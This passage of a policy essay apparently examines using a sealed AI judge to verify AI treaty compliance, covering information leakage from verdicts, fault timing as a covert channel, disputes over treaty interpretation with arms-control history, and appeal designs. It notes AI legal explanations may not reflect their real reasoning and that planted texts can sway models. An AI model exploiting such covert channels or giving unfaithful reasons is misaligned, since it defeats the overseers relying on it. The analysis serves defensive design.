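Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". A sealed judge reveals far less per inspection than inspectors would. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, and a choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits. An answer carries less when both sides can mostly predict it. If both think a breach is 1% likely, a yes-or-no answer carries 0.08 bits on average. Baker and colleagues warn that a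 few kilobytes of output could be enough to leak an algorithm.

Yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a precise figure if the inspecting state can choose its questions freely. Suppose it knows only that a training run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It asks whether the total exceeded 5×10²⁴. If the answer is "no", it asks about 2.5×10²⁴, and if "yes", about 7.5×10²⁴. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 12 answers narrow it to about 2.4×10²¹ FLOP, or 1/4,096 of the original range. From that figure and an outside estimate of the model's ability, the state could work out how efficient its rival's training methods were.

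If the parties instead fix 12 cut-offs before the first inspection, the answers can show only which of 13 intervals the total falls in, which reveals at most 3.7 bits instead of 12. A single fixed cut-off reveals at most one bit, however often the inspecting state asks about the same run. The treaty should also fix the questions in advance, because a state that could ask about one laboratory or one week at a time could map its rival's projects without changing the cut-off.

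How often the judge answers also affects how much it reveals. Daley points out that a series of narrow results may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. A rival can also store the answers and analyse them later with better AI. The judge could reveal less by releasing one answer for the whole country every six months, on a fixed day, instead of one for each project.

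But combining answers compounds their errors. If the judge examined 990 compliant projects, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, and reported a breach whenever it flagged one, it would almost never clear the country. It would have to recheck every flagged project inside the sealed environment before releasing the combined answer, and this would help less to the extent that the rechecks repeated the original errors.

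Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals the verdict, so cryptography can't remove the information in the verdict itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also proves that there is no general method for producing such proofs when a check depends on an outside judgment, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. A general method does exist if whoever makes the judgment signs each answer cryptographically. Signed verdicts from a sealed judge fit this approach, but both states must then trust the signer to sign only genuine answers.

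Faults can also leak information. If the judge crashes only on very large files, the inspecting state can infer from a crash that the file was large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) recommends counting what aborted checks reveal toward the total disclosure, and warns that even accurate answers can reveal a lot over time.

The treaty could set a limit of five faults a year for each state. If honest faults affect 0.2% of 1,000 inspections a year, a state should expect about two and would exceed five in only about 2% of years. A sixth fault could then trigger a joint technical investigation. Someone who controlled when faults happened could use five of them to send about 43 bits, because there are about 8×10¹² ways to place five faults among 1,000 inspections. The judge should therefore rerun a failed inspection before its verdict is due, and the inspecting state should learn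 only the total number of faults, at the end of the year. If the total is five or fewer, it carries at most 2.6 bits.

### When the answer is "inconclusive"

Without an "inconclusive" verdict, the judge would have to guess in borderline cases, and its guesses would look as certain as its best-supported verdicts. But "inconclusive" can reveal more than "yes" or "no". If the judge can calculate a compute total to within 3%, an inspecting state that knows the records are complete can infer from "inconclusive" that the total is within about 3% of the limit. The inspecting state should therefore not learn whether a close result or missing records caused the verdict. The inspected state needs to know, so that it can supply any missing records.

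Either side could abuse an "inconclusive" verdict. If it has no consequences, a state that has broken the treaty will prefer it to "breach" and keep poor records on purpose. The inspecting state might use every inconclusive verdict as an excuse to demand its rival's code.

Baker and colleagues list responses that the parties could use in order of severity. Applied to a sealed judge, they might work like this:

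1. The inspected state has 30 days to add records or explanations, and the judge answers the same question again.
2. If the verdict is still "inconclusive", the judge examines a larger sample or every record from the sites concerned.
3. If that fails, agreed people may read the relevant files, starting with the inspected state's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the other side's inspectors.
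4. In an emergency, the inspecting state can demand that the chips concerned be switched off during the investigation.

The later steps take the inspected state's time and money and expose some of its secrets, which gives it a reason to keep good records. Pausing chips is expensive enough that the treaty should limit it to suspected breaches that could soon cause serious harm. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from splitting one large violation into a series of small, ambiguous ones. For example, a state might lose some of its permitted training compute after a third unresolved verdict in a year.

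The parties should write the follow-up questions in advance too. Otherwise, an inspecting state could use an "inconclusive" verdict to start asking a series of questions that each halve the remaining possibilities, which the fixed list was meant to prevent. These steps assume that more evidence would help. If the judge has every record but can't answer because the clause has two meanings, the parties have to decide what the clause means.

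## Who settles a dispute over how the judge read the rule?

Suppose the judge reports that a model's training compute exceeded the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspected state, State A, objects. The judge counted 11×10²⁴ FLOP: 7.6×10²⁴ for initial training, 2.0×10²⁴ for generating data, and 1.4×10²⁴ for adjusting the model's weights while customers were using it. State A could make any of three complaints, and each, if upheld, would lower the total to 9.6×10²⁴, which is within the limit.

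| Complaint | What State A argues | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge got the facts wrong | One training job crashed and restarted, so 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP appear in two logs | Repeating the sum |
| The judge misread the rule | The annex counts a whole "batch" of data if any of it went into training. State A made the data in ten equal rounds and used three, and it regards each round as a batch. The judge treated all ten as one | Deciding what "batch" means |
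| The rule never covered this case | The negotiators had in mind models that stop learning before release, so updates during use aren't "training" | A decision by the parties |

If the complaint is about arithmetic, an ordinary program can repeat the sum inside the sealed environment, and the inspecting state learns only whether the verdict changed. If the rule never covered the case, more evidence won't help, because the parties have to decide whether to extend the rule. A misreading is the hardest complaint to handle, because checking it requires knowing how the judge understood a term such as "batch", and the judge's reasoning stays inside the sealed environment.

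### Why the judge's reasons don't settle it

The judge's reasons may reveal State A's secrets. If the judge explained that it had combined the ten rounds because one script produced them all from the same model in the same week, a rival would learn a good deal about how State A makes its data. Showing the explanation only to State A would reveal no secrets, since State A already knows what is in its own files. But then only State A could check the judge's reading, and it would also learn how to arrange its next ten rounds so that the judge counted them separately.

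Governments already worry about explaining how they caught a violation. When the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia kept asking for more details to find out how the Americans had detected it, according to ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies.

AI systems also write plausible legal arguments that may not be what produced their decisions, as Posner said in the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why this problem may be worse in law than in mathematics. A false step in a long calculation usually spoils the answer, so the written steps have to resemble the ones the model relies on. In a legal argument, a fudged premise can make a conclusion easier to reach.

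The parties can test whether a reading changes the verdict without trusting any explanation. The judge would decide the case twice more, once with State A's definition of "batch" written into the annex and once with the inspecting state's. If both runs end in "breach", the choice of definition doesn't matter. In this example, State A's definition gives 9.6×10²⁴ and the other gives 11×10²⁴, so the verdict depends on the definition. The inspecting state learns little else from the extra runs, but they can't show which definition is correct.

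### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

Arms control has produced several disputes of this kind. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In Article V, the two countries promised not to develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II defined the defences in terms of the interceptors, launchers and radars of the time. Agreed Statement D dealt separately with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

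Under the traditional reading, a country could develop and test lasers only as part of fixed, land-based defences. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test new technologies and banned only their deployment. This reading gave more freedom to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build missile defences in space.

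Both sides could argue from the text. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which supports the new reading, argues that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future technologies. According to an American account in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Soviet officials held that Agreed Statement D banned deployment and couldn't authorise anyone to create such weapons.

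The history was also divided. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that Soviet negotiators had refused to ban futuristic systems. Senator Sam Nunn relied on officials' statements to the Senate before it approved the treaty, and those statements implied the traditional reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that Sofaer called the language ambiguous, and that the chief American negotiator and most of the delegation said they had intended the traditional reading.

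A day after McFarlane's appearance, Paul Nitze, another negotiator, warned in a secret memorandum that the new reading could backfire. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Nitze noted in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that this charge depended on reading one passage in light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence depended on reading that passage alone. If the United States read single sentences in isolation to permit its lasers, it would find it harder to object to the radar. Any state that asks a sealed judge for a convenient reading takes the same risk, because the judge would apply that reading to its rival too.

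The argument ended without a ruling. After European allies complained, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the traditional reading in practice, though it considered the new one fully justified. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in July 1993 (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). The treaty ended in June 2002, after the United States withdrew.

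### A missile's range and the INF Treaty

The dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was about both the facts and what the treaty meant. The treaty didn't cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and its ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. Topychkanov and Davis explain in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that the treaty let a country test a missile over a banned distance from a fixed launcher on land if the country meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air.

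In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. American intelligence concluded that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its name, and denied that it could fly that far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 covered less than 480 kilometres. With complete flight records, a sealed judge could have established the distances and whether both sets of tests used the same missile. It would have had trouble deciding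 what Russia intended when it used the fixed launcher.

Russia in turn accused the United States over its MK-41 launchers in Romania, which Russia suspected could fire banned cruise missiles. Part of that dispute was whether a launcher breaks a ban if it could be converted. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that the launchers couldn't be converted. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, arguing that an inspection couldn't confirm its range. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

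### The test ban's missing definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), but it doesn't define an explosion. The United States reads the ban as "zero yield", meaning that no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. This reading allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, even though they release a little nuclear energy.

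The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, derives this standard from the negotiating record, including a proposal by President Clinton in August 1995. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that the treaty never defines what it bans and that the State Department was relying on past quotations from diplomats and leaders to support its interpretation.

American agencies even differed over whether Russia had accepted the standard. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not complying, partly because it had not affirmed the words "zero yield". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* points out that State Department fact sheets from 2011 had reported that Russia accepted the standard. In a 2020 report, the State Department accused Russia of failing to meet the "U.S. 'zero-yield' standard", but admitted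 that it didn't know how many forbidden experiments, if any, Russia had carried out in 2019 (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

This dispute is still open. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump has accused both Russia and China of testing, which they deny. The treaty is not in force, so nobody can use its procedure for inspecting a suspected test site. Such tests would be very hard to detect from a distance, but a sentence about chain reactions in the 1996 text would at least have prevented the argument over what the ban covers.

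### What consultative commissions can do

American and Russian arms treaties usually set up a consultative commission, in which officials from both sides discuss complaints in private. They can agree on what a word means, but neither side can outvote the other. The INF Treaty's commission met for the 31st and last time in December 2017, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

A commission can help when both governments want to keep the treaty. Topychkanov and Davis report that in 2019 Russia complained about New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Russia said it couldn't verify that the United States had permanently converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use. The treaty's commission met twice that year, and both countries kept meeting their obligations.

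The ABM Treaty's commission only partly settled another undefined boundary. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but didn't specify how these differed from defences against shorter-range ones. The Clinton administration promised to settle the boundary in the commission, "not unilaterally", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The two sides eventually agreed on defences with slower interceptors, but each could decide for itself about faster ones (Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*).

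A commission for a sealed judge would have an extra difficulty, because the inspecting state wouldn't know which project had caused the dispute. Russian and American officials could at least discuss a named missile.

### How international law reads a treaty

Lawyers have a common method for arguing about a treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets it out, and states that haven't joined the convention accept the same rules as custom. The United States signed but never ratified it. An interpreter considers:

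- the ordinary meaning of the words, in good faith;
- their context, including the preamble, the annexes and related agreements;
- the treaty's object and purpose;
- later agreements about its meaning, and later practice that shows the parties agree on it;
- other relevant rules of international law.

A word can have a special meaning if the parties intended one. Negotiating records are a supplementary source, used mainly when these steps leave the meaning unclear or absurd. If texts in two languages differ, the interpreter looks for the meaning that best reconciles them.

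These rules would probably have favoured the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. Both countries had followed it for years, while Sofaer relied on negotiating records, which carry less weight. But the rules wouldn't have required that reading, because a country that hasn't tested space lasers may not have been ready to.

The rules also help interpret "batch". Its ordinary meaning is unclear, so the purpose of the clause matters. The clause is meant to keep rejected data in the total, and it would do little if every small round were a separate batch. Lawyers prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect, so the judge's reading looks better than State A's unless the rounds were separate projects.

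### Machines that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty. To interpret the treaty, the agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules or special ones written into the treaty. According to the article, the Vienna Convention's rules would probably be workable, but negotiating records may be scattered or closed, the body of other relevant law may be almost unlimited, and the treaty may support several readings.

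Special rules give the parties more control. The parties could define new terms such as "latent-space reasoning", which is close to what the design rules above try to limit. They could also create a tribunal that rules on hypothetical cases before real ones arise, to give the agents decisions to follow. The law of the sea already has its own specialised court. The main danger is that a tribunal may drift from what the governments wanted, and they may then leave the treaty.

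Unlike a sealed judge, such an agent interprets a treaty to control its own behaviour, and the article doesn't treat its conclusions as binding on anyone else. The article also predicts that when a clause has several defensible readings, governments will want their agents to choose the one that favours their own interests, as government lawyers often do. A shared judge can't favour both sides, so it needs rules for choosing one reading.

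### Can later practice reach a frozen judge?

If the model and prompt stay the same to keep verdicts consistent, those verdicts won't reflect anything the parties agree on afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests frequent retraining or a database of later agreements. A database suits a frozen judge better, because retraining would replace the model the parties had tested. Both states could sign each entry, and the judge would read the entries along with the annex. Even a short entry changes the prompt and could shift verdicts on unrelated clauses, so the parties should rerun their trial cases after each addition.

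Unwritten practice is a bigger problem because sealing hides it. Suppose that every six months for five years, the judge accepts State A's ten rounds of data generation as separate batches. The inspecting state sees ten verdicts of "compliant" but never learns that State A generates data in rounds, so its silence can't mean it accepted State A's definition. Only conduct that both governments can see, such as their public declarations, could show that they agree.

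*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could count the agents' own decisions as practice, since each agent might leave a record of tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. This would be a mistake for a sealed judge, because an early misreading would become evidence that the misreading was correct.

A frozen judge does have one advantage, because nobody can influence it by planting texts online after its training ends. Governments may plant such texts to change how AI models read the law. The article describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, and later tests in which leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33% of the time. A state that expected the treaty could still have planted texts before the training ended.

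### Five ways to hear an appeal

| Remedy | Most useful for | What the inspecting state learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the case on a second agreed model | Wrong facts, careless reading | One more answer | Both models may share a mistake |
| Release only the clause relied on | Finding where the dispute lies | Which rule mattered | Doesn't show how the judge read it |
| Put an invented equivalent case to the judge in the open | Misreading | The kind of activity in dispute | The cases may differ in a way that matters |
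| Disclose the file in steps to a small mixed panel | Misreading, when the details matter | Whatever the panel members remember | Leaks, and a split panel |
| Issue binding guidance for future verdicts | Cases the rule never covered | The new rule | Doesn't decide the present case |

The second model is the easiest remedy to use and should come first. If its reading differs from the judge's, the verdict becomes "inconclusive" until somebody resolves the question. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models often make the same errors.

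Naming the clause reveals little, at most 2.6 bits, because the counting annex proposed earlier has six rules. But naming the "generated data" clause would suggest to a rival that State A depends heavily on such data. State A could therefore see the clause first and decide whether its appeal is worth revealing it.

An invented case lets both governments read the judge's reasoning about the disputed word. They might ask about an imaginary laboratory that wrote 50 sets of practice questions with one program over a month and trained on 20. Each state should submit ten such cases every quarter, whether or not it has a dispute, so that its rival can't easily tell which one is based on a real case. State A will be tempted to leave out whatever counts against it, such as the fact that it planned all ten rounds together. Someone other than the judge, with access to the file, therefore has to confirm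 that the invented case matches the real one, because State A disputes the judge's view of what matters.

A panel could start with the disputed log entries and ask for more only if those weren't enough. Daley recommends a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical tests of a monitoring system. That panel would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but protect its methods. An appeal panel could work the same way, but it would help only if both governments trusted it to keep their secrets and describe the result fairly.

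Guidance works best when neither government knows which of them it will help. After a verdict, both will know who gains from each definition of "batch". They should therefore discuss doubtful words on a schedule, using the invented cases. They may also disagree about whether a proposal is guidance or a new obligation. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed confining Reagan's space defence programme to the laboratory for ten years. US Secretary of State George Shultz rejected this as changing the ABM Treaty rather than interpreting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

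Every remedy needs a deadline, because AI developers can finish a large training run in months. The INF dispute lasted five years after the first public accusation, and Russia had reportedly deployed the missile by December 2016. While an appeal continues, the treaty could apply the stricter reading to new work and postpone any penalty for work already done. This would delay a state even if it won its appeal, so the panel should have weeks rather than months to decide.

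### Who should sit on the panel

Past treaties offer some evidence on whom rival states let in to inspect. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 inspection arrangements in 31 agreements, using a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two parties, 58 of the 61 arrangements had the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more members, 53% of arrangements did, while 26% used a body the treaty created and 21% used an existing outside organisation.

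International bodies accounted for only 21% of all arrangements in the data, but they carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which usually follow a suspicion of cheating. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which uses the same database, suggests that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

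Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the data cover who inspected rather than who interpreted the rules. The data on challenges also come mostly from treaties with many members, so they don't show that Washington and Beijing would accept outsiders. Still, the two governments could handle factual complaints themselves and add members from other countries only for disputes over what a rule means. A panel of two Americans, two Chinese and a chair from a third country couldn't deadlock, but both governments would have to agree on the chair before a dispute made every candidate look biased.

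Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. They propose triggering these inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. An appeal could also start automatically whenever the second model disagreed with the first.

### Should a machine's reading bind a state?

Supporters of a binding reading can argue that states already accept binding decisions from tribunals they don't control. If the parties choose the judge, test it and agree in the treaty to accept its reading, their consent gives it authority. A binding reading also stops an accused state from avoiding consequences by offering its own definition. The judge would apply the same reading to both countries, and neither could threaten or bribe it.

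The case against also starts from consent. Under international law, an interpreter looks for what the parties jointly meant, and they may never have agreed to the meaning the model finds in an unforeseen case. The model can't be questioned in public about why it chose one reading, and it bears no responsibility if it is wrong. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that people have some reason to assume a human judge shares the drafters' concepts, but less reason to assume this of a machine. Posner, in the same lecture, wanted a human to decide close calls so that people could argue about the decision.

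The argument against letting the judge decide is stronger when the case depends on the meaning of a word. If the judge gets a sum wrong, both states can later accept the correct answer, but a wrong reading changes what a state promised. The argument is weaker if the parties have already settled similar cases, because the judge is then applying their decision.

One compromise is to let a disputed reading bind at once but lapse after 60 days unless the panel confirms it. An accused state would then gain from delaying the panel, so the 60 days should get longer if it refuses to appoint a member or supply a document. If a reading instead stood until the panel overturned it, the accuser would gain from delay, and a machine's interpretation could bind a state for years without any person approving it.
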